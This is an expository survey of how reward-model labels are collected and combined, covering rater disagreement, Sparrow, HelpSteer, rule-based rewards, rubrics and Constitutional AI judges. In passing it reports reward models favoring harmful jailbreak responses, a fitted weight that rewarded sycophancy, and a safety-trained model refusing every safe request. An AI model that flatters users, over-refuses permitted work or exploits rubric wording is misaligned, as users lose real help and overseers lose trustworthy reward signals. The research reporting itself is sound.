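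Reward models seem to have especial difficulty with questions that have several good answers. For *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The estimates are guesses about public opinion, but they come closer to it than a single rater's choice does.

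### What the combined label means

If labels record what raters want, combining them is a problem in social choice, the study of how groups should decide when their members want different things. The raters who dislike the fax machine joke haven't made a mistake. Asking a thousand more people would measure the split more precisely, but the developer would still have to decide whether to follow the majority, seek a compromise or give different people different toasts. Ge and colleagues argue that the usual way of fitting reward models suits noisy observations of a single truth, and that real differences in values call for explicit standards of fairness.

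If labels are judgments under a shared standard, adding raters can reduce error. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that a majority vote between two options becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right with the same probability above one half and their errors are independent. Under these conditions, if each rater applies a guideline correctly 73% of the time, a majority vote among three raters will be right 82% of the time, and among eleven raters 95% of the time.

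If a confident tone misleads most raters, and each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven will be right only 25% of the time. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding raters, as seems to have happened when OpenAI's raters compared summaries.

Coyne concludes that if raters are standing in for the designers or judging a fact, a developer can usually train on the majority verdict and treat dissent as noise. If raters are evidence of what a community thinks, the developer should keep the percentages, because it is trying to measure the spread of opinion. If raters have authority, how to handle disagreement depends on what would be fair, with majority rule as a natural starting point.

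Neither approach works when raters read a rule differently. Suppose the policy is to give survival figures only when a user asks for them, and 60% of raters think the nurse asked by saying she can't stand doctors who talk around things, while 40% think she didn't. Everyone may be applying their reading perfectly, so a vote wouldn't cancel out mistakes. It wouldn't balance people's interests either, because the raters may not care whether the nurse sees the figures. The guideline author could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the policy.

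Broad terms such as "helpful" can lead to the same problem. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and gives the example of OpenAI's instruction to make sure responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters could take that as asking them to apply company policy, their own idea of harm or the community's. An average of all three may not match any of them. Anthropic's combined data is a similar case, since a reward model that favors the harmful response in 25% of jailbreak pairs applies neither question's standard.

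### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

We might expect better-qualified raters to agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After training together for 90 minutes, they used a detailed rubric to score each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

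The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight, with reliability ranging from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those that risked punishing ADHD-related behavior, although one might expect the safety rules to be clearer for suicide.

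In interviews afterward, each expert described a different approach. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C looked for attention to culture and context, and gave the lowest scores overall.

The widest gap was on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response acknowledges the limits of AI. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Expert C gave high scores only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A gave high scores if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither expert's judgment.

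Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no better measurement could resolve. But the psychiatrists also seem to have read the rubric differently when scoring boundaries. Specifying in the rubric whether a reminder is required would probably bring their scores together, even if they still disagreed about what a chatbot should do. Much of the gap might also disappear in pairwise comparisons, because an expert who marks down both responses for lacking a reminder can still say which is better.

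The study shows that expertise, a shared rubric and joint training don't guarantee agreement, but three raters are too few to show how common such disagreement is among psychiatrists.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to preserve disagreement. The simplest is the soft label, which records that three of five raters chose A, not just that A won. A Bradley–Terry model can represent this only as a smaller gap between the scores.

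*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set. For every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score A higher should match the share of raters who prefer A. For the three toasts, one reward model with a weight of 51% and another with 49% would reproduce every vote. The developer could then train a language model on each reward model and either let users choose between the language models or combine their answers. The method doesn't require knowing who the raters were, and in tests it matched the split in people's votes better than any single reward model could.

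The method assumes that each rater has a consistent ranking, and the votes can't confirm this. Suppose every pair of toasts splits 50–50. Half the raters may rank A over B over C and the other half the reverse. Or half may rank B over A over C and the other half the reverse. Or everyone may be guessing. All three produce the same votes, so the method could report two opposing points of view when the clicks were random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses. In this example, such rankings would show if everyone was guessing, because all six possible orders would then appear equally often.

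*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses data that identifies each rater. It learns a few basic reward functions, fits a mix of them to each rater, and treats the resulting models as potential jury members. This assumes that disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If a rater misread the guideline, that rater's model would reproduce the misreading when used on the jury.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that when a model represents each response's score as a bell curve, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all its predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how widely opinions about a response vary. They add two labels to each response, showing whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality, and this improved results on four datasets. But the labels came from other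 reward models or AI judges, so the size of the measured disagreement depends partly on those systems' standards of quality.

Padmakumar and colleagues also use an AI model, collecting ten votes from it on each pair to simulate a group of raters. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the gap they train for between the two scores. On questions with several good answers, this raised the correlation with estimated public opinion from 0.57 to 0.63. The method assumes that an AI model's repeated answers vary as people's opinions do, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

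None of these methods can by itself show whether a dissenting label is a preference, a mistake or another reading of the rule. If a quarter of raters miss that a response names the wrong president of South Africa, a method that preserves disagreement will preserve their error too. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even when every dissenting label is reasonable, a developer can lose the benefit of preserving disagreement by choosing one target answer at the last step when several would have been acceptable.

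## Rewards built from separate rules and attributes

A rater who picks the better of two responses also decides how much each of their qualities counts, and the label doesn't record that decision. Developers can instead collect a score for each quality and combine the scores themselves, usually with a weighted sum:

r = Σ w_k s_k

Here s_k is the response's score on criterion k, w_k is the weight of that criterion, and r is the reward.

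In the biopsy example, the developer's policy is to give survival figures only when a user asks. Response A gives the nurse the survival rate, and response B leaves it out. Suppose A scores 0.9 on helpfulness but only 0.5 on rule compliance, because it is debatable whether she asked. B scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.9 on rule compliance.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on compliance | Reward for A | Reward for B |
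|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78 | 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62 | 0.18 + 0.63 = 0.81 |

A wins with the first pair of weights and B with the second. They tie when helpfulness has a weight of 4/7 (about 0.57). Even if raters agreed on all four scores, someone would still have to choose the weights.

### Sparrow: one question per rule

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and could quote web pages as evidence. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats, not claiming to have feelings and not offering financial advice. They drew on published research about harmful language and consulted an in-house lawyer about the rules on professional advice.

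In one task, raters picked the best of several responses. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then said whether it had. That second answer is almost purely a guideline judgment, because even a rater who wants stock tips has to report that the chatbot gave financial advice.

The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of label. The preference model gives each response a score. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule.

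For reinforcement learning, they averaged the rule scores and added the result to the preference score, after rescaling each by its running mean and standard deviation because their ranges differed. A change of one standard deviation in either score therefore had the same effect on the reward, though nobody had argued for weighting them this way. The relative weight of the original scores could also change during training. If violations became rare and the rule scores bunched together, each remaining violation would lower the reward more.

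Sparrow could also generate eight responses and show the user the best one. For this step the researchers multiplied the scores, using a geometric mean across the rules. If a response certainly follows 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last, its ordinary average is 0.96 but its geometric mean is 0.82. Multiplying therefore penalizes a single flagrant violation more heavily than averaging does.

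When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on the preference scores alone produced responses that raters liked more but that broke the rules more often. Many of the people who supplied preferences had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it. Glaese and colleagues give this as one reason Sparrow didn't improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. They had also collected less data on those rules.

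### HelpSteer: five scores per response

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets use scores for general qualities instead of verdicts on rules. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, objected that existing datasets didn't specify what made one response more helpful than another, so a model could learn to favor long responses whatever they contained. About 200 raters in the United States scored some 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

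- **Helpfulness:** how useful the response is overall.
- **Correctness:** it has no mistakes and covers everything the user asked for.
- **Coherence:** it is clear and consistent, and doesn't repeat itself.
- **Complexity:** its language ranges from words a child would understand to those of an expert.
- **Verbosity:** it ranges from terse to long-winded, given what the user would expect.

On the scales for complexity and verbosity, a high score is neither better nor worse than a low one. A rater who dislikes long answers can report that a response is wordy, and the developer decides how wordy the model should be.

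In one worked example from the guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. A response that only copies the passage's opening sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. A single overall rating would not have shown that the response was perfectly coherent but not at all helpful.

Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness scores. Correctness had the strongest correlation with helpfulness, at 0.85. In *HelpSteer2*, where stronger models wrote the responses, that correlation rose to 0.94, while verbosity's fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Raters may have considered a response helpful mainly because it was correct. But their overall impression of the response may also have influenced both scores, as happened when Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers about specific errors.

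### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Safety policies often specify exactly how a model should refuse, and raters may depart from them where the instructions run out. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that some OpenAI raters favored responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. Their alternative uses very few human labels on safety:

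1. Researchers break the policy into propositions, which are simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or judgmental language.
2. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
3. Rules rank the possible combinations. When the model should refuse, a brief apology and a clear refusal rank highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and the forbidden content ranks last.
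4. Researchers generate four responses of known rank for each prompt and fit weights that reproduce the ranking.

The total reward is R_tot = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i, where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons and each φ_i is a probability from the language model.

For each pair of ranked responses, the fitting loss is max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better). If the ideal refusal totals 2.4 and a judgmental one totals 2.0, the loss is 0.6. Once the better response leads by at least 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the weights, but in the Bradley–Terry model a larger lead always reduces the loss a little further.

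Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on ordinary human safety labels and with training on helpfulness data alone. The evaluators were researchers who knew the safety policy well, so the results measure how closely each model followed the policy.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
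| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score weights avoiding unsafe content and avoiding needless refusals equally. A developer who thought one unsafe response was worse than several needless refusals could reasonably choose the model trained on human labels, so the comparison of methods also depends on a choice of weights.

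The first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. The problem came from the responses shown to the raters, not from their judgments. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data had come with a refusal for raters to mark down. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals by hand, but some of the remaining caution may come from which responses the raters saw.

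### Rubrics written for each prompt

Sparrow's rules and HelpSteer's attributes were the same for every request, but by 2025 researchers were also training models with rubrics specific to each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each medical or science question, usually from a reference answer. The model marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

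The reward is the weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and a response misses only the important one, its reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.76. The researchers also tried showing an AI judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which let the judge decide how to weigh the criteria.

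In a controlled comparison, Gunjal and colleagues used different rewards to train versions of a small language model on health questions. They tested each version on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. In every row of the table, an AI judge gave one overall score during training.

| What the judge saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
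|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric made from a reference answer added twelve. HealthBench uses rubrics, which may favor models trained with them. But in the main experiments, rubrics also improved results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to a judge without a rubric. A generic list of criteria used for every prompt did worse because it missed what particular questions required.

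Rubrics may also discourage padding. In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria raised the number of responses that met every criterion from 21 to 30 out of 81, while average length fell by a third. By contrast, OpenAI's summaries grew longer when the company trained on overall comparisons.

### Who sets the weights

Developers have found several ways to set the weights, and not all of them involve deciding how much each criterion matters.

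| System | Source of the weights |
|---|---|
| Sparrow | The spread of each score, through rescaling |
| HelpSteer2 | A search for weights that best separate winners from losers on a benchmark |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Rankings that follow from the written policy |
| Rubrics as Rewards, weighted version | The researchers, using categories that an AI model assigned |
| RubricArmor | Equal weights for all criteria |

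Even when all criteria have equal weight, whoever writes the list controls how much each quality counts. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines the reward as the fraction of criteria that a response meets. In such a rubric, splitting "is accurate" into "has correct dates" and "has correct names" makes accuracy count twice as much relative to the other criteria.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to fixed points because they don't reflect how well a criterion separates the responses a model is currently producing. Their method treats the answers as evidence of a single underlying quality, much as examiners estimate ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. This is sensible if all the criteria measure the same quality. In the biopsy example they conflict, and knowing how well each criterion measures quality doesn't determine how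 much helpfulness to give up to follow policy.

Fitting weights to overall comparisons can reintroduce rater preferences. Suppose the developer asks one rater to choose between the two biopsy responses and fits the weights to the answer. If the rater picks A, helpfulness must have a weight above 0.57. If they picked A because they would want the number themselves, a first-person preference has set the trade-off between helpfulness and policy for every user. If the guideline author made the choice, the same weight would record a guideline judgment.

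OpenAI's weights therefore don't depend on raters' preferences about safety, because the rankings came from the policy. Its total reward still includes preferences to the extent that the helpfulness labels record them. It is less clear what Nvidia's weights reflect. *HelpSteer2* combined the scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, using the weights that best distinguished the winning responses on RewardBench. That benchmark mixes correct answers to math and coding problems with human and GPT-4 judgments of chat responses. The weights also can't be read as priorities, because helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together.

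Preference can also enter earlier, when someone chooses the criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has an AI model write rubrics that explain existing preference labels, then revises or discards any rubric that doesn't pick the same winner as the label. The resulting criteria are explicit, but they restate the preferences already in the labels, including any bias.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitted weights can reward the wrong behavior, and that researchers can correct such errors when they can inspect the weights. The researchers turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its model should behave, into 329 scored criteria. They used 89 of these in their experiments and fitted the weights to rankings by AI models that were supposed to follow the constitution. For one model, Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy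 was positive, so flattering the user increased the reward even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this error and correct it. Penalizing sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of poems and arguments depend much less on whether users said they liked the work.

Gaebler and colleagues could also change a model's priorities without collecting new labels. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved responses to the right, including on topics absent from training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made models more helpful but also more harmful. The same criteria can thus serve opposing priorities, and Gaebler and colleagues say their method doesn't determine which priorities a model should have.

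Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each. For example, experts could supply evidence about accuracy, while contractors apply company policy as its authors would. Someone must also decide how to weight the dimensions. One of Coyne's sample questions asks raters with authority how they would weigh helpfulness against harmfulness as representatives of the community. None of the systems in the table put that question to the public.

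### Scores compared with choices

Separate scores also allow training by regression, in which the reward model learns to predict the score a rater gave. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. Bradley–Terry training uses only which response won. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same prompts and responses. Raters first scored each response on the five attributes, then said which was better and by how much, without the option of a tie.

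| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, with clearer preferences counting for more | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then the weighted form of Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

The best version of each method did about equally well, and the researchers conclude that the format matters less than using all the information raters gave. A further adjustment raised the combined method to 94.1%. The four extra attributes didn't help the reward model pick the better response, so on this evidence the reason to use them is that they let people inspect and adjust the reward.

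Comparisons did seem to record something the scores missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of this must be chance, because three raters choosing "slightly better" at random would all pick the same side a quarter of the time. But a five-point scale is coarse, and two responses that both deserve a 3 can easily differ in ways people notice.

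### Taste and overall impressions

Criteria such as "clear" still depend on taste, because raters need some sense of what good writing is like to apply them. HelpSteer's guidelines define perfect coherence partly as being "perfectly clear", which is little help to two raters who disagree about clarity. In *HelpSteer2*, agreement on coherence reached a kappa of only 0.43, compared with 0.79 for correctness. These figures overstate the difference, because nearly all responses scored close to the maximum for coherence, leaving little variation for raters to agree on.

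Scoring attributes separately limits what a rater's taste can affect. A rater's idea of clarity influences the coherence score, but the developer can reduce that score's weight without changing the weight for correctness. Narrower criteria leave even less room for taste. The largest language model that Mu and colleagues tested as a grader matched the researchers' answers on 94% of propositions, including whether a refusal was judgmental. In Coyne's terms, it extended the researchers' judgment to new cases, and their taste became part of the standard. Experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that very narrow criteria can also make a rule stricter than anyone intended.

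A more serious objection is that a list can miss qualities people notice in the whole response. A retirement toast can be warm, short and free of jokes about age, and still be dull. More than a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness scores was unrelated to the other four attributes, although some of that must be noise. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge used the rubric to make a single assessment of the whole response, and they say fixed weighted sums can be brittle. Mu and colleagues likewise expect their method to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay.

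A rater's overall impression can reflect a confident tone or a stereotype, so leaving those influences out of a rubric can be an advantage. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately biased preference labels toward recommending stereotypically male jobs to men and female jobs to women. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias. Models trained with the rubric mostly didn't, because it had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but no way to record which gender should get which job. However, a rubric can also leave out qualities the developer wants, and a model trained to score well on it may get worse in those areas. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also list exploiting the wording of criteria among the field's open problems.

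Sparrow and OpenAI's rule-based rewards deal with this by keeping an overall score and adding rules to it. For essays, Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for things like avoiding slang and human comparisons to judge whether the piece is coherent. The rules cover what the developer can spell out, while the rest of the reward still depends on what raters meant by "better".

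## Labels produced by AI judges from written principles

A developer can also have a language model compare responses using written principles instead of a guideline. Researchers call the model a judge and the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels on harm. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 principles, which they say they chose in an ad hoc way for research purposes.

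### How Constitutional AI produces a label

In a first stage, a model that human feedback had already made helpful criticizes and rewrites its own harmful answers, and a fresh model learns from the rewritten versions. The labels come from the second stage:

1. The newly trained model writes two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior.
2. A program draws one of the 16 principles at random. One of them asks which response is less harmful, and tells the judge to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
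3. The judge, a separate language model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked A and B. A few worked examples by the researchers come first, and the text breaks off where the answer should go.
4. The researchers read off the probability that the judge would continue with A and the probability that it would continue with B, and rescale the two so that they add up to 1.
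5. They train a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, with these probabilities as its targets.

Suppose the judge compares the two retirement toasts. It gives a probability of 0.12 to A, which has the fax machine joke, 0.48 to B, and the remaining 0.40 to other words. Rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities for A and B become 0.2 and 0.8. The preference model's loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Labels from five raters, four of whom chose B, would have the same effect, though they would reflect disagreement among people rather than one model's uncertainty about its answer.

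Using these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. In another version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers set the strength of the labels themselves by confining every probability to between 40 and 60%. A judge that was almost certain then counted as 60% sure, and the target gap between the scores was never more than about 0.4.

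The preference model's training data included 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by the AI judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people. The chatbot's training in helpfulness therefore still depended on human labels, whose meaning is uncertain.

Crowdworkers judged the new chatbots more harmless than ones trained on Anthropic's earlier human labels. Part of this improvement reflects a change of standard. These crowdworkers had instructions, which the earlier raters lacked, to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Bai and colleagues think the earlier raters often rewarded evasion.

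Too much training on the new labels also made some chatbots preachy or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human raters, they would have had to collect new labels.

### A judge with almost no instructions

Other versions of RLAIF don't use a constitution. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful and harmless conversation. Google had trained this judge to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. The judge received either a basic prompt, which essentially asked which response was better, or a detailed one that resembled a human rater's guidelines. The table shows how often the judge agreed with existing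 human labels.

| Task | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Helpful conversation | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Harmless conversation | 69.4% | 70.1% |

The detailed instructions made little difference, so most of the judge's standard apparently came from its training rather than the prompt. Changing the judge had a much larger effect. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0% with the largest version of PaLM 2 to 62.7% with the smallest. Smaller judges also tended to favor a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first response would produce a label of 50–50.

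Models trained on the AI labels did about as well as models trained on human labels in two tasks and better in the third. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the output of the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. In the third task, they rated 88% of its responses harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

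They also note that the judge's best agreement with human raters on summaries was 78%, slightly above the 73 to 77% agreement between people. This comparison favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs of summaries where the human rater had been highly confident.

### Whether such a label contains a preference

No human chose between the two responses, so the label can't be a first-person preference. In Constitutional AI, the label depends on both the text of a principle and the judge's learned interpretation of words like "ethical". Bai and colleagues describe the preference model as a distillation of a language model's "interpretations of a set of principles". The label is therefore most like a guideline judgment, although a label based on a principle about what a wise and polite person would say is close to a judgment about norms.

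Coyne divides the label in a similar way. The principles extend the designers' judgment because they are specific enough to express some of the designers' views. The judge adds a kind of evidence, drawn from its training text, about what the words in the principles mean and how people apply them. When the judge is prompted only to pick the better response, there is hardly any designers' judgment to extend.

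A constitution can give an AI judge almost as little guidance as that prompt. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce a fairly harmless assistant, though specific principles gave finer control. If a principle amounts to little more than "do what is best for humanity", the labels depend almost entirely on how the judge interprets it.

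Liu and colleagues take the opposing view that an AI label is a cheap estimate of a human one. On their account, RLAIF replaces the probability that a person would choose A with an AI model's approximation of it. The main questions are then how close the approximation is and how its errors affect training. There is a good case for this view, since people wrote the text from which judges learn, and some judges, including the one that reasoned step by step in Constitutional AI, also learned directly from human feedback. Google's results show that the estimate can be good enough to train on.

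When an AI judge estimates what people would choose, its label records a prediction rather than a choice. What the judge estimates also depends on what the human labels recorded. The summary labels in the Google study came from OpenAI's raters, who had learned to judge as the researchers did, so a judge that matched those labels perfectly would reproduce guideline judgments.

The two views lead to different decisions when a principle conflicts with public taste. Suppose the judge marks down the fax machine joke because a principle forbids jokes about age, but a survey finds that most people like the joke. A developer who wants to estimate human preferences should correct the label, while one who wants the principle applied should keep it.

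### When principles conflict or don't apply

Judges of either kind need some latitude, because a list of principles rarely settles every case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare this latitude to the discretion of a court. They used 21 principles that other researchers had written to start a public consultation. The principles included being as helpful as possible and not endorsing cruelty. They applied these to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets with human labels. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o decided which response each principle favored, if either.

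Principles favored opposite responses in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favored either response, or at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, which the researchers call a consensus. Each principle was neutral more than half the time.

The table shows how often human raters and several models chose against a consensus in Anthropic's data. The researchers also ranked the principles by how often each one won when it conflicted with another. The last column gives the share of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from the human raters. A random ranking would average 50%.

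| Who chose | Chose against a consensus | Priorities reversed from the human raters' |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on their labels | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 35.1% |

When principles conflicted, the human raters sided most often with those against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They sided least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense for labels about harm. The last three models in the table mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. On the other dataset, human raters went against a consensus less often, in 14.4% of cases for the overall label.

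Buyl and colleagues call choices against a consensus arbitrary, which is too strong, because neither the raters nor the models saw the 21 principles when they chose. A consensus can also rest on a single principle of doubtful relevance. In one of the paper's examples, a user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor, and GPT-4o judged that answering with a question better avoided giving professional advice. The researchers also note that GPT-4o's own low arbitrariness figure mainly reflects its agreement with itself.

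The finding that principles often conflict or don't cover a case is better supported. In Constitutional AI, the random draw of a principle partly decides such cases. Suppose that 4 of the 16 principles favor giving the nurse her father's survival rate (response A), 12 favor leaving it out (response B), and the judge assigns 90% probability to whichever response the drawn principle favors. Over many similar cases, the average probability of A is (4 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1) / 16 = 0.30, and the preference model learns to score B about 0.85 higher. Adding eight rewordings of the four principles that favor A would make the two responses tie, because repeating an idea gives it more weight, much as splitting a criterion does in a rubric.

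### Extracting principles from human labels

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) derive written principles from human labels. A language model proposes rules that might explain each label. A program then groups similar rules, tests how well each one predicts the labels and keeps the best few. An AI judge uses these rules to try to reproduce human labels that were not used to produce them.

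On AlpacaEval's 648 comparisons, each labeled by four human raters, GPT-4o reproduced 68.5% of the majority labels when given the extracted rules and 72.6% when prompted only to rank the responses as people would. The 68.5% is poor evidence that the rules explain the labels, because GPT-4o would have matched most of them without the rules.

Even a large improvement in accuracy wouldn't show that raters had followed the rules. Findeis and colleagues emphasize that quite different lists of rules can predict the same labels equally well. If raters choose the more accurate answer and accurate answers tend to be longer, a rule in favor of length will predict many of their choices. PRISM's participants had no guideline, yet rules extracted from 30 choices by people born in one region raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those same choices from 58% to 77%. The rules favored concise answers, which may describe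 the participants' taste.

Extracted rules are more useful for finding patterns that a reward model might learn. A rule favoring numbered lists predicted 73% of the AlpacaEval labels to which it applied. A reward model can learn that pattern whether or not any rater cared about lists.

### Criteria that go against a judge's tendencies

If a judge already favors truthful, polite answers, giving it a principle that favors them doesn't test whether it follows principles. Findeis and colleagues ran a harder test. They reversed every AlpacaEval label, so that the response people had rejected became the winner, and extracted principles from the reversed data.

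| Judge | Agreement with reversed labels, no rules | With extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

GPT-4o did almost as well here as with the original labels (68.5%), so it apparently followed rules that went against its tendencies about as well as rules that matched them. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly kept to its usual choices. However, it reached 84% on a small artificial dataset whose rules favored false, useless or rude answers, perhaps because each rule was blunt and the responses differed in obvious ways.

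The researchers suspect that a few contrary rules can push a judge into an "opposite persona" that reverses its choices even on pairs no rule covers. A judge in that state would score well on this test without applying the rules closely. It would be a poor choice for a developer who wants one unusual rule, such as a ban on jokes about age, among many ordinary ones. A better test would add a single contrary rule, then count the judge's mistakes both on the pairs it covers and on the rest.

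These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more faithful. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with more than 90% of the consensuses in Anthropic's data without seeing any principles, so agreement with ordinary principles is weak evidence that a judge has used them. *C3AI* observed in 2025 that researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows a specific principle in its constitution. The weight that rewarded flattery in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments may be another sign that AI judges can depart from a constitution.

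Judges are probably more faithful to narrow criteria, like the simple propositions in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, because these leave little to interpret.

### Principles written by the public

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are more transparent than "opaque choices by crowdworkers" and easier for the public to debate. This is true of the principles as written, but not of how the AI judge interprets them. People outside the company can also write a short set of principles.

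For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries.

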